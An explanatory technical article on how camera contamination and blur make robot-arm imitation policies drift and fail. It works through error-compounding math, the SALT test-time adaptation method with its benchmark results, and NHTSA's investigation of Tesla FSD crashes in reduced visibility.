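Suppose K is 0.2 and a smudge causes a constant misreading of 4 mm. The gripper stops moving when e + m is 0, so the error settles at −4 mm, where the camera shows the gripper exactly in line with the handle. If the gripper starts in perfect alignment, it is 0.8 mm to one side after one step, 2.7 mm after five and 3.6 mm after ten. A larger K gets it to its final position sooner but doesn't change where it stops.

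Now suppose that the misreading comes from electronic noise, which changes independently from frame to frame with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ of 4 mm. The new misreading is unrelated to the existing error, so their variances add:

next variance = (1 − K)² × variance + K² × σ²

The variance levels off when both sides are equal, which gives

variance = K² × σ² / (1 − (1 − K)²) = K × σ² / (2 − K) = 0.2 × 16 / 1.8 = 1.78

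The standard deviation is the square root of this, or about 1.3 mm. The gripper acts on only a fifth of each misreading, and misreadings in opposite directions largely cancel. With K = 1, nothing would cancel and the error would be 4 mm. But a small K also slows the gripper, which at K = 0.2 needs about ten steps to reduce a real error of 20 mm to 2 mm.

Water creeping across a lens causes misreadings that change slowly. If successive misreadings have a correlation r, the variance above is multiplied by (1 + (1 − K)r) / (1 − (1 − K)r). With r = 0.9, the standard deviation is 3.3 mm, much closer to the smudge's 4 mm than to the 1.3 mm of independent noise.

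If the noise is normally distributed and a grasp fails when the gripper is more than 5 mm off, the noise alone spoils about 0.02% of grasps. The smudge alone spoils none, because its 4 mm error is within the tolerance. Together they spoil about 23%. A persistent error can therefore do no visible harm in a test and still use up most of the robot's margin for other errors.

### A persistent offset in trained policies

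Learned policies don't have a fixed K, but simulated ones show a similar difference between persistent and independent errors. In *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, Malili (2026) trained policies on two tasks, picking up a can and fitting a square nut. The policies received the object's position as numbers instead of camera images, and Malili added fresh random noise to these readings during training.

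The policies learned to discount the noisy reading. People who demonstrate a task steer towards the object, so the position of the arm also indicates where the object is. A policy can combine this clue with the reading, and the weight it gives to the reading is

α = V / (V + s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the noise and V is the variance of the policy's estimate from the arm's position alone. For one type of policy on the can task, α was 0.25 with 12 mm of noise, which implies that √V is about 7 mm. If the reading shifts by 10 mm while the arm stays where it is, such a policy acts as if the can had moved by only 2.5 mm.

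This protection against a smudge does not last once the policy controls the arm. The policy follows the shifted reading a little, and the arm's new position then seems to confirm that the can is there. Until the gripper touches the can, the policy receives the same inputs as if the can stood 10 mm to the side. Malili tested persistent offsets in 15 policies that had passed checks set in advance. In all 15, the aim shifted by more than predicted from α, and 8 followed the offset fully.

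An open-loop test of such a policy can therefore greatly underestimate the effect of a constant misreading. Policies with a lower α, which discount the reading more, also succeeded less often. These results come from simulation with artificial offsets, and a real smudge may hide or distort the object as well as shift its apparent position. Still, they suggest that training with fresh noise in every frame prepares a policy poorly for dirt that stays in place.

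### When each step enlarges the error

In the gripper example, each step multiplied the existing error by 1 − K, or 0.8. Control engineers call this contraction. Let a be this factor and suppose that each step also adds a new error b, for example because the policy's movements are slightly inaccurate. After n steps from a perfect start, the error is

b + a × b + a² × b + … + aⁿ⁻¹ × b = b × (1 − aⁿ) / (1 − a)

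With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 mm, the error levels off at 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1 mm. If each step instead enlarges the existing error by 5% (a = 1.05), the same formula gives 4 × (1.05ⁿ − 1) mm, which grows without limit.

| Steps | Each step shrinks the error (a = 0.8) | Errors only add up (a = 1) | Each step enlarges the error (a = 1.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 mm | 2.0 mm | 2.5 mm |
| 20 | 1.0 mm | 4.0 mm | 6.6 mm |
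| 50 | 1.0 mm | 10.0 mm | 41.9 mm |

After ten steps, the last two columns differ by only half a millimetre, so a test with short episodes could easily miss the growth.

The same formula applies to the smudge. A 4 mm misreading adds K × 4 = 0.8 mm of error per step, so the error settles at 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 mm, as before. With a = 1.05, the same 0.8 mm per step would add up to 26 mm after 20 steps.

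A corrupted image can also change a, the factor that multiplies the error at each step. If blur makes the policy respond more weakly to what it sees, K, the fraction of the error it corrects per step, might fall from 0.2 to 0.05. Inaccurate movements that used to cause an error of 1 mm would then cause one of 0.2/0.05 = 4 mm. A water drop could be worse, because it can turn the image upside down. If the gripper is too high but appears too low, the policy moves it further up. Each step then multiplies the error by 1.2, and 1 mm grows to about 6 mm in ten steps.

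### Unfamiliar states, contact and accidents

Even with a clean lens, a policy that corrects small errors may enlarge bigger ones. People who record demonstrations seldom miss the handle by 20 mm, so their recordings give a policy few examples of how to recover from a miss that large. A smudge that causes such a miss also makes the image unfamiliar, and the policy may respond badly to the two problems together even if it could cope with either alone.

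Contact between the gripper and an object changes how errors develop. In free space, an arm that is 4 mm too far left usually stays that far off if it carries out the rest of its planned movements. When a finger touches a mug, the same error can determine whether the finger slides past the handle or pushes the mug away. Contact can also reduce an error, for example when two closing fingers centre a small block between them.

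Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, measured the growth of errors directly on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At many points in each task, he made one action slightly wrong, then compared the following steps with an undisturbed run. He fitted the difference between the two with an exponential curve,

difference after j steps ≈ starting difference × e^(λ × j)

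so a positive λ means growth. In one version, the arm replayed the rest of its recorded actions. In the other, the policy took a new observation and replanned at every step.

For most states, the measured rate was too small or too uncertain to show whether errors grew or shrank. Among the clear cases with replayed actions, errors grew more often than they shrank. In one group of tasks, the median λ was 0.009 for picking up a can and 0.017 for fitting a square nut. Over the 24 steps Goyal used, these rates enlarge an error by 24% and 50% respectively. Replanning seldom turned clear growth into clear shrinkage, so feedback from a learned policy doesn't reliably correct errors.

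The constructed factor of 1.05 gives faster growth than these medians, since it more than triples an error in 24 steps. Goyal also found that most of the growth came early, so a rate measured over the first few steps can greatly exaggerate the error after fifty. The 42 mm in the table therefore illustrates exponential growth and is not a forecast for a typical arm. However, Goyal disturbed only one action, while a smudge can disturb every replan.

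Some errors can't be described by a growth factor. If the gripper drops the mug and breaks it, or the mug rolls off the table, no later correction can make the episode succeed. A 6 mm error may be recoverable during the approach but can cause such an accident when the fingers close.

### Bounds on imitation errors

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage from imitation errors can grow with the square of the episode's length. Suppose an episode has T steps, each of which can cost at most 1, and that the policy differs from the demonstrator with an average probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator encountered. Then

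extra cost ≤ T² × ε

The chance that the policy ever departs from the demonstrator's actions is at most T × ε, and a departure can spoil at most T steps. With 60 steps and ε = 1%, the expected number of spoiled steps is therefore at most 60² × 0.01 = 36, or more than half the episode.

In the worst case, the policy never recovers from its first mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. If the program has a 1% chance of a mistake when the previous item is correct, the paper's formula gives about 13 expected mistakes in 60 steps, compared with 0.6 if mistakes had no after-effects.

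Ross and colleagues' own method, DAgger, provides the missing examples of recovery. The learned policy controls the robot, the expert supplies the correct action for every situation it gets into, and the policy trains again on all the data so far. After enough rounds, the main term of the bound is

extra cost ≤ u × T × ε

where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The probability ε now refers to situations that the learned policies encounter, so it may be larger than before. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small number and the damage grows only in proportion to T. With u = 5 and ε = 1%, it is 3 for 60 steps. But nobody can undo a broken mug. If a mistake can ruin the whole episode, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

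Both results concern errors of imitation, and engineers normally measure ε with a clean camera. To cover a smudge, let δ be the probability that it changes the policy's action in a situation the demonstrator encountered. The policy with the dirty lens can differ from the demonstrator only if it already did so with a clean lens or if the smudge changed its action. The first bound therefore becomes

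extra cost ≤ T² × (ε + δ)

With δ = 1% as well, the bound is 72, which is more than the maximum loss of 60 for the whole episode, so it is no longer informative. Using DAgger to prepare for a smudge would require running the policy on dirty images, because the smudge changes which situations the robot gets into. The expert would still need a clean view to give the right answers.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

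These bounds count each action as right or wrong. That suits a game controller with a few buttons, but a robot arm's movement almost never matches the demonstrator's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) therefore measures how far the actions differ.

They call a system stable if the effect of any disturbance shrinks at least as fast as C × ρᵗ after t steps, where ρ is less than 1. If the robot and its policy together form a stable system and each action is wrong by at most Δ, adding up the fading effects gives

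error ≤ C × Δ / (1 − ρ)

The gripper has C = 1 and ρ = 0.8, so with Δ = 0.2 mm the limit is again 1 mm. The formula can also cover a corrupted image if the policy is stable with clean images. We then treat the smudge as an extra error in each action, and Δ = 0.8 mm gives a limit of 4 mm. However, Δ has to be the largest change the smudge causes anywhere the robot goes, including situations it reaches only because of the smudge.

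It is harder to establish whether a learned policy is stable. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that there are systems in which errors fade both when the robot is left alone and when the expert controls it, but grow when a learned policy controls it. For any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from demonstrations, the error in at least one such system grows in proportion to 1.05ᴴ over H steps, up to a limit. That is a factor of about 11 after 50 steps and 132 after 100.

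A policy can't learn from the demonstrations which correction is needed. In a simplified version, the next error is either 1.05 or −1.05 times the current one, plus the policy's correction. The expert knows which case applies and makes no errors, so the demonstrations look the same in both. A correction of −1.05 times the error removes it completely in the first case but multiplies it by −2.1 in the second. No fixed multiple shrinks the error in both cases.

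Simchowitz and colleagues built these systems to be difficult, so their result doesn't show that errors grow exponentially when a robot picks up a mug. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states prevent exponential growth, and policies that use randomness or action chunks can avoid it in these systems. But in some systems where errors also grow when the robot is left alone, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential growth.

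The experiments also give a reason to distrust scores on stored data. As training continued, an ordinary policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but its error when controlling the system rose. In this theory, policies observe the state exactly, so a smudge on the lens would add to an error that exists even with perfect information.

### A bound for corrupted observations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, start from the opposite problem. They take a policy as given and ask how much it can lose when it receives false observations. The real scene stays the same, as it does behind a dirty lens. Their bound is

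loss ≤ α × (largest change in the policy's choice of action)

Here α is a constant unrelated to Malili's. The change is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the policy chooses each action with the same probability as before and 1 if the old and new choices have no overlap. The constant is

α = 2 × (1 + γ / (1 − γ)²) × (largest reward per step)

The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, so 1/(1 − γ) acts as an effective episode length. Its square appears here much as T² does in Ross and Bagnell's bound.

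With γ = 0.98 and rewards between 0 and 1, a policy's total discounted reward is at most 50 and α is 4,902, so the bound is informative only if the distance is below about 0.01. For a policy without randomness, the distance is 1 whenever the action changes, so Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the actions. If this noise has a standard deviation of 5 mm, a smudge that shifts an action by 1 mm already gives a distance of about 0.08.

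The bound is so loose partly because it covers the most harmful false observations possible. In one of the paper's experiments, a simulated one-legged robot earned an average reward of 3,168 with correct observations and 2,915 with random errors. When software searched for the worst errors within the same size limit, the reward fell to 734. The effect of dirt could lie anywhere between the two, because its errors aren't chosen to exploit the policy's weaknesses but don't average out like random noise either.

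The mathematics assumes that the false observation depends only on the current state, in a way that does not change. Dried mud in front of a fixed camera fits this assumption, but water running down the lens does not. The bound also compares the policy only with the same policy given clean observations. Comparing a robot with a dirty lens to the demonstrator requires adding the policy's imitation error on clean images to the bound.

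### A 1% risk at each of sixty replans

Suppose a smudge gives each replan a 1% chance of a fatal error, such as knocking the mug off the table. If an episode has 60 replans and the risks are independent, the chance of failure is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ = 45%

In the real-robot tests in *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026), successful trials with a clean camera took a median of 20 to 35 replans, depending on the task, which is somewhat fewer than sixty. With 35 replans, the same calculation gives 30%.

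A fixed smudge breaks the assumption of independence, because a mug that is behind it at one replan is probably still there at the next. The smudge may also matter only at certain moments, such as when the fingers close. In each of the following constructed cases, an average of 1% of replans would be fatal:

| How the risk is distributed | Episodes that fail |
|---|---|
| 1% at every replan, independently | 45% |
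| 20% at each of three replans during the grasp, independently | 49% |
| 20% of episodes in which all three replans during the grasp would be fatal | 20% |
| 10% at every replan, but only in one episode out of ten | 10% |
| every replan would be fatal in one episode out of a hundred | 1% |

Without any assumption about how the risks are related, the failure rate can be anything from 1% to 60%.

### Action chunks

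Each decision based on an unfamiliar image can lead to further errors, and a robot makes fewer decisions per episode when it uses longer action chunks. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes this as a common argument for executing many actions before replanning. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks keep a learned policy stable if errors fade on their own while the robot carries out a chunk. Goyal's measurements suggest that simulated arms seldom clearly meet this condition.

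In the gripper example, a constant misreading leaves the gripper 4 mm off, however many steps it takes between images. With independent noise, chunks increase the error. If the gripper plans a chunk of five steps from one image, each correcting a fifth of the distance it expects to remain, together they correct 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the perceived error, so K is effectively 0.67. The standard deviation of the error rises from 1.3 to 2.8 mm because the gripper averages over fewer images.

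A long chunk can help when the smudge hides the handle only briefly. If the policy planned the grasp just before the gripper moved behind the smudge, the arm can finish the movement without another image. But if it planned from the bad image, the arm carries out several wrong actions before it can correct them. Lee and colleagues' real arm executed 25 actions between replans at 30 actions per second, so it moved for about 0.8 seconds without using its cameras.

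### Memory

A policy that remembers earlier images can average out noise that varies independently from image to image. Averaging four images reduces a 4 mm error from such noise to 4/√4 = 2 mm, but a 4 mm error from a smudge stays the same however many images are averaged through it. Memory is more useful against a smudge if it contains a clear view, from before the lens got dirty or from a moment when the smudge covered something else.

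Even an action chunk can serve as a short memory. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the policy SmolVLA predicts 50 actions but executes only 8 before it replans. If the lens gets dirty before then, the 42 remaining actions still come from a clean image. They are most useful if the scene hasn't changed, and they don't help if the lens was dirty from the start.

Memory can also prolong a mistake. Malili cites earlier research in which policies with access to past observations learned to copy their own previous actions. This often works in demonstrations, because people usually keep moving in the same direction. But if a smudge has sent the gripper the wrong way, such a policy may keep going that way even after the handle comes back into view.

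### A second camera

A second, clean camera can reduce the error caused by a smudged one. If a policy gave equal weight to a 4 mm misreading from a smudged table camera and a correct reading from the second camera, the gripper's error would settle at 2 mm. But training only with clean cameras doesn't teach a policy to give a dirty one less weight. If the policy had learned to rely on the table camera for 80% of its estimate, the error would be 3.2 mm.

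In simulations, Lee and colleagues added blur or fog to the camera images during the task and left it in place until the end. SmolVLA succeeded in 71.5% of episodes with clean images, 54.0% when only the table camera was affected and 43.9% when both cameras were. Keeping the wrist camera clean therefore avoided about a third of the loss.

More lenses also mean more places for dirt to collect. If a policy needs two lenses and each has an independent 5% chance of being dirty, the chance that at least one is dirty is almost 10%. But a second camera makes a persistent error easier to detect, because a smudge on one lens makes the two estimates of the mug's position disagree by 4 mm in every frame. With only the smudged camera, the alignment would look perfect. To use the disagreement, the robot needs software that compares the two estimates, or a policy trained with one lens dirty.

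## SALT, corruption that begins in the middle of a task

A splash of sauce or a burst of steam usually reaches the lens while the robot is working. By then the policy has received clear images of the scene and often has a plan made from one. Most of the robot-arm tests described so far don't cover this situation, because their images are bad from the first frame. Lee and colleagues start the corruption partway through the task. Their method, SALT (Self-supervised Adaptation from Leftover Trajectories), uses that earlier plan to correct the policy while the task continues. This is test-time adaptation, in which a network keeps learning while it is in use. The robots in RobustNav also adapted this way, but they had about 166,000 steps, while SALT has only the rest of one episode.

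### Blur and fog partway through an episode

The simulated tests run 200 episodes per corruption, 20 for each of the ten tasks in LIBERO-10. The five corruptions are the four blurs and the fog from LIBERO-Plus. Each starts at a random point 30% to 70% of the way through the task, measured on a clean run from the same starting position, and lasts until the episode ends. It affects both the table camera and the wrist camera, so it represents steam in the room better than a splash on one lens.

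None of the five corruptions hides part of the image, as mud would. Gaussian blur resembles defocus, and fog covers the picture with a pale haze, as condensation does. But according to *SimpleMemVLA* (2026), which tests another model on LIBERO-Plus, the fog pattern changes at random from frame to frame, so it doesn't persist as a film of droplets would.

The table gives success rates for two policies with and without SALT.

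| Condition | SmolVLA | SmolVLA with SALT | GR00T N1.7 | GR00T N1.7 with SALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.5% | 70.5% | 81.5% | 82.0% |
| Motion blur | 63.0% | 68.5% | 76.5% | 78.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 25.0% | 43.0% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Zoom blur | 29.0% | 42.0% | 53.0% | 63.5% |
| Glass blur | 56.5% | 58.5% | 40.0% | 54.0% |
| Fog | 46.0% | 54.0% | 78.0% | 78.5% |
| Average of the five | 43.9% | 53.2% | 58.7% | 66.0% |

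Without SALT, SmolVLA lost 46.5 points under Gaussian blur but only 8.5 under motion blur. *SimpleMemVLA* offers a plausible reason: motion blur and glass blur smear edges but preserve the layout of the scene, while strong Gaussian blur erases the outlines of objects. The results for GR00T N1.7 don't fit this explanation, since glass blur was its worst condition and fog hardly affected it. Testing one policy is evidently a poor way to predict which kind of blur will harm another.

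The corruption changes the planned movements immediately. Lee and colleagues compared each new action chunk with the unexecuted part of the previous one, which covers the same future moments. For SmolVLA, the median difference, normalised for each task, rose from 0.172 just before the corruption to 0.442 at the first bad image. They measured this on replayed clean runs, so the increase is the direct effect of the bad image, before any error in the arm's position could add to it.

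### Earlier and later starts

In a separate test, the corruption started at a fixed point in each episode. SmolVLA succeeded in 33.5% of episodes when the corruption started 10% of the way through, 40.0% at 25%, 45.1% at 50% and 53.9% at 75%.

Compounding errors would produce this pattern, but so would a constant risk at every replan without compounding. The loss also grew more slowly than the time with bad images. Compared with clean episodes, the loss was 17.6 points when corruption began at the 75% mark and 26.4 points when it began at the halfway mark. If losses grew with the square of the time, as in Ross and Bagnell's worst case, doubling the time would have quadrupled them.

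This is only weak evidence against compounding. The averages combine mild and severe corruptions, and the last quarter of a task may contain a difficult step, such as putting down the second object. A struggling robot also continues until the time limit, so it can make many bad replans even when corruption starts late. With SALT running, the policy updated itself an average of 17 times when corruption started at 75% and 44 times when it started at 10%.

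Without SALT, SmolVLA succeeded in 71.5% of episodes with clean images, 57.2% when the corruption cleared after eight replans, and 43.9% when it stayed. The eight corrupted replans therefore caused about half of the loss, even though the images were clean afterwards. With motion blur, success was practically the same whether the blur cleared (63.5%) or stayed (63.0%). The robot may have dropped something during those eight replans or reached a position from which it couldn't recover, but success rates don't show which.

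In *CALVIN-MAX*, Pakdamansavoji (2026) separated the time at which a change starts from the robot's earlier history. Ten policies each attempted chains of five instructions, and the same change began either at the start of an instruction or while the robot was carrying it out. One change added noise and blocked 10% of the image, in some cases on both cameras. Averaged over the ten policies, it lowered performance by 16.5 points when it began at the start of the instruction and by 10.0 points when it began mid-motion.

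The robot probably did better when the image changed mid-motion because it had less left to do. When Pakdamansavoji returned the arm and the policy's memory to the start of the instruction but left the image changed, every policy did worse, by 3.0 to 20.4 points. Part of this drop came from the rewound robot having fewer steps left to finish the task.

The change also made the next instruction harder. When the robot completed the affected instruction, it succeeded on the next one 85.5% of the time without a change, 78.0% if the change was present from the start of the affected instruction, and 77.5% if it arrived mid-motion. This suggests that the change hinders each instruction afresh, with little sign that errors grow from one to the next. However, these figures include changes such as moved blocks, and they leave out episodes in which the first error made the robot fail the affected instruction.

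It also matters whether the camera fails before or after the grasp. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced one camera's image with a black frame, as if the lens were completely covered. π0.5 succeeded in 21.3% of episodes when the wrist camera's image was black from the start, and in 77.3% when it went black only after the gripper had closed. With a clean camera, it succeeded in 95.3%.

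SALT also tested a frozen image, and its effect grew with time. For the first 20 steps after the wrist camera froze, the arm moved in almost exactly the same direction as with a live image. By steps 50 to 79, the two directions were practically unrelated, because the scene had changed since the image froze. Mud on a lens is more like the black frame, since it can change the movement at the first replan.

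### Learning from the leftover plan

When SmolVLA replans just after the image has gone bad, it still has 42 of the 50 actions it planned from the last clean image. The arm could carry them out, but it would be moving without feedback. SALT uses them to teach the policy how to respond to the bad image.

Lee and colleagues checked whether the leftover actions were good enough for this. At 1,000 points where a corruption began, they calculated what the policy would have planned from a clean image. The leftover actions, though planned eight actions earlier, had a median distance of 0.643 from that plan, compared with 1.294 for the new prediction from the corrupted image.

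At each replan, SALT works as follows:

1. The policy predicts a provisional chunk from the new image.
2. A detector compares the image's internal features with those from the previous replan. If they have changed by more than a threshold set on clean runs, adaptation starts and continues for the rest of the episode.
3. The software lines up the 42 leftover actions with the first 42 of the new chunk. The ninth action of the old chunk and the first action of the new one refer to the same moment.
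4. Five short training steps adjust the policy so that its prediction from the bad image moves closer to the leftover.
5. The adjusted policy predicts the chunk again. The arm executes the first 8 actions, and the other 42 become the target at the next replan.

The training in step 4 follows from how SmolVLA produces movements, which is by gradually turning random noise into actions. SALT mixes the leftover actions Y with noise ε,

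mixture = (1 − τ) × Y + τ × ε

where τ is between 0 and 1. The policy receives the mixture and the bad image, and has to predict ε − Y. Suppose a leftover movement is 4 mm, the noise is 10 mm and τ is 0.5. The mixture is 7 mm and the correct answer is 6 mm. Subtracting 0.5 × 6 mm from the mixture gives back the 4 mm movement, so a policy that predicts the difference correctly can recover the clean plan from noise.

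Only 2,560 numbers in SmolVLA can change. Each one scales one component of an existing weight matrix by a factor between e^(−0.15) and e^(0.15), which makes the component at most about 14% weaker or 16% stronger. All of them reset to their original values when the next episode begins.

### Why one update is not enough

SALT raised SmolVLA's average success rate under corruption from 43.9% to 53.2%, and GR00T N1.7's from 58.7% to 66.0%. For both models, it recovered about a third of the success lost to corruption. When corruption affected only the table camera, SALT raised SmolVLA's success rate from 54.0% to 60.4%.

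The target has to match both the current episode and the current moment in it. When Lee and colleagues shifted the leftover by four actions, or used a plan from another episode of the same task, the benefit disappeared. They also tried an ideal target that a real robot wouldn't have, the plan the policy would have made from a clean image. Success rose only to 56.9%, still 14.6 points below the result with clean images, so errors in the leftover don't explain most of the remaining loss. Five small training steps may be too few to make the policy act correctly on such a bad image.

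The team also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Version | SmolVLA's average success with corruption |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.9% |
| One update, when adaptation starts | 45.5% |
| Updates at every replan, each from the original weights | 45.0% |
| All updates except the one when the corruption begins | 48.9% |
| Full SALT | 53.2% |

A single update teaches the policy to handle one bad image, but eight actions later the arm has moved and the image is different. The correction partly carries over. When the team tested updated policies on an image not yet used in training, even those last updated three replans earlier produced plans closer to the clean plan than the original policy did. Policies updated more recently came closer still.

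The version without the first update still gained 5.0 points, which is puzzling because it learned only from plans made with bad images, except in the 9% of episodes where the detector started adaptation too early. Some of SALT's benefit may come from keeping successive plans consistent, whether or not the original plan was clean. The results for BID, another method in the comparison, support this. BID leaves the policy unchanged and chooses among 16 candidate chunks, partly by how well they agree with the previous one. It raised success to 46.0% with SmolVLA and to 63.1% with GR00T N1.7, where its gain was more than half of SALT's.

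SmolVLA took 559 ms to replan with a SALT update on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 135 ms without SALT, and the arm has to wait for the new chunk of actions. Restoring images with the CRT adds far less time.

Replanning more often, a simpler response to a sudden change, doesn't reliably help. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of actions between replans for four policies and applied eight kinds of mid-task change, including sensor noise. At every setting, the change lowered success by at least 11 points. One policy, X-VLA, did better with fewer replans, succeeding in 39.2% of changed episodes when it replanned every 16 actions and 10.8% when it replanned every 2.

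### A mesh over the camera

Lee and colleagues also tested SmolVLA on an SO-101, a small robot arm with an overhead camera and a wrist camera. The tasks were to put two toy cats in cups, put a block in a drawer and close the drawer, or stack blocks. About 30% of the way through a task, software added Gaussian blur or fog to the images from both cameras, or the operator switched off the lights or placed a mesh in front of the overhead lens.

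The mesh is the closest thing to lens contamination in these trials, because a fine mesh so close to the lens would dim and soften the picture much as a dusty film does. Unlike dirt, it appeared during a three-second pause in the robot's movement, and the wrist camera stayed clean.

The table adds up the completed trials over the three tasks, out of 60 per condition.

| Condition | No adaptation | BID | SALT |
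|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Fog | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Lights off | 10 | 10 | 17 |
| Mesh over the overhead camera | 6 | 12 | 14 |

With clean cameras and no adaptation, the robot completed 30 of 60 trials. The mesh reduced this to 6, a much larger loss than oil on a lens caused in the *StableVLA* trials, though the robots, policies and tasks were different. SALT raised the number to 14, a gain of 13 percentage points that is only just larger than its margin of error, and BID did almost as well. Across all four conditions, SALT completed 47 of 240 trials, compared with 21 without adaptation and 32 with BID, so its benefit is unlikely to be due to chance.

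The team's main measure gives partial credit, such as 0.25 for touching the first cat. On this scale, SALT raised the average from 0.51 to 0.62 with the lights off or the mesh in place, and from 0.46 to 0.61 with blur or fog added by software. These scores make the robot look more capable than the counts do. The robot may also have earned some of the credit before the disruption, when it could still see clearly.

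### A lens that is dirty from the first frame

SALT depends on having a plan from before the image was corrupted, but a short clean period at the start is enough. When the corruption was present from the first replan, SmolVLA succeeded in 32.5% of episodes without adaptation and 32.9% with it. When the corruption began 10% of the way through the episode, SALT raised success by 16.5 points, more than with any later start.

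SALT has a serious limitation for dirty lenses, because dirt usually outlasts the task. If sauce splashes onto the lens while the robot is putting away a mug, SALT can help it finish with that mug. When the next episode begins, the software restores the original weights but the lens is still dirty, so every leftover plan comes from a dirty image. If the smudge makes the mug appear 4 mm to the left, the leftover plan and the new prediction can contain the same error, and learning from one does not correct the other. Keeping the adapted weights for the next episode might help, but the robot would also keep any mistakes it had learned.

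A different approach is to collect a little data under the new conditions. Li, Zhang and colleagues adapt a policy with one-shot training that changes about 4,000 parameters in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025). For new camera viewpoints in LIBERO, the success rate rose from 48.5% to 87.1%. A similar adjustment might work for a lens with dried mud on it, though someone would have to demonstrate the task first.

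*Test-Time Training for Visual Foresight Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a method for policies that predict future images as well as actions. The policy learns from the difference between the image it predicted and the one the camera later records. This doesn't require a clean plan. But a dirty lens also smudges the recorded image, so the policy may learn to predict the smudge without learning to act correctly despite it.

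### Corruption that builds up gradually

Condensation spreads over a lens gradually. To imitate this, Lee and colleagues blended the clean image with the corrupted one, from fully clean at the first replan to fully corrupted eight replans later. SALT raised SmolVLA's success rate from 37.6% to 46.0%. With Gaussian blur, the rate rose from 13.5% to 28.0%. The first few images were still nearly clean, so the early leftover plans were useful targets.

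For this test, the team switched off the detector and updated the policy at every replan, which made replanning take about four times as long on average. The detector compares only neighbouring replans, so it can miss a change that is small at each step. It can also miss sudden changes, and with GR00T N1.7 it never started adaptation in 246 of the 1,000 corrupted episodes, most of them with motion blur or fog. For policies that process each camera separately, the detector uses only the table camera, so a splash on the wrist camera alone would not trigger it directly.

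Eight replans are only 64 actions, or about three seconds at LIBERO's 20 actions per second. Steam from a pot can fog a lens that quickly, but grease from cooking builds up over days. By the time the grease affects the robot's movements, the robot has started many episodes with a slightly dirty lens.

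## Tesla's camera-based driving system in reduced visibility

SALT's detector only has to start an adaptation, but when a car's software notices a bad image on a public road, the car has to slow down or the driver has to take over in time. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is the most widely used example. Its neural networks steer, accelerate and brake using camera images. Despite its name, FSD is a driver assistance system, and a person has to watch the road throughout. Tesla now calls it "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

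The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, has been investigating crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in poor visibility since October 2024. It is examining whether FSD detects when visibility is too poor for its cameras and whether it warns the driver early enough.

### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened the case with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), a summary of four crashes. In each, a Tesla with FSD on had entered an area where sun glare, fog, airborne dust or something similar reduced visibility. One car killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, the car that killed the pedestrian was a 2021 Model Y and the other three were Model 3s.

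In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded this preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis. The summary that opened the new phase, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes. NHTSA learned of two of the five additional crashes from Tesla and the other three from mandatory crash reports or the media. The totals of one death and one injury had not changed. NHTSA also plans to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

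| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 2,410,002 cars |
| 5 November 2024 | NHTSA sends Tesla its first list of questions |
| May 2025 | NHTSA asks how Tesla's planned robotaxis will cope with poor visibility |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades the case and extends it to an estimated 3,203,754 cars |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends 24 further requests, with answers due on 12 August |
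| 6 August 2026 | NHTSA gives Tesla more time for some of the answers |

The number of cars rose partly because the later figure includes models from 2025 and 2026. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reports that NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would be by September 2027. An engineering analysis is usually the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The analysis was still open and had not led to a recall in August 2026, when NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) recorded the extension.

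### Missed fog and late warnings

In mid-2021, Tesla began to replace its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone and introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras see too little. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this system either missed the poor visibility or alerted the driver only just before the crash. The summary that closed the preliminary evaluation, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), adds that Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of this kind. In each of those, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

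The two failures can have the same cause. If fog hides the car in front, the image may look much like an empty road, and a policy that responds only to what is visible may keep driving at full speed. A detector therefore has to distinguish an empty road from one the cameras can't see.

Tesla started work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

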